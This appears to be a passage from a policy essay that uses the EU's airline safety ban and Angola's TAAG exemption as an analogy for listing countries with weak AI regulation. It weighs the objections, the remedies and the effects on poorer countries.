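Angola's state-owned airline, TAAG, shows that a firm can win an exemption from a ban on its country. The EU banned all Angolan airlines in 2008, let TAAG fly under restrictions from 2009 and cleared it in 2019. Checks continued after that. In April 2025 EASA told TAAG that it intended to suspend its authorisation, but dropped the process in June after accepting the airline's plan to correct its faults, according to an EU regulation reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law.

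An AI developer could similarly ask a foreign regulator to test its model and inspect its security. The main problem would be cost, because a start-up in Luanda would lack the government backing that TAAG had. The regulator could charge small firms less, or test only models capable of serious harm.

The EU lets airlines see the file and respond before it bans them, and its regulations describe the faults it found, so outsiders can check whether a ban rests on safety evidence. An independent review could also overturn a bad decision, as the EU's highest court did when it struck down two data-protection ratings of the United States. But a fair hearing doesn't give a poor country the money to fix real faults.

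### Which objections remain?

| Objection | Most useful remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Others wrote the standard | A real say for countries without leading developers | A small group may settle the main rules first |
| Careful firms suffer for their regulator's faults | A separate route to approval | Small firms may not be able to afford it |
| Poor countries can't pay for reform | Lighter duties for countries that host little risky work, plus technical help | Reform can still take many years |
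| Exclusion denies people the benefits of AI | Limits only on large clusters and closed weights | Dependence on foreign providers |
| Safety is a cover for protectionism | Published evidence, hearings and independent review | Powerful states may still avoid a listing |

Fairness also limits how much pressure a list can apply. For a country that sells no AI abroad, the threat of losing access to AI would work better than an import ban, but it would also do the most harm to people who had no part in the regulator's failures. In most such countries it would do little for safety, because they host no dangerous development. The hard cases are poor countries that host large data centres. Withholding further chips from them could reduce a real danger, but it could also deprive them of one of their few chances to build an AI industry.
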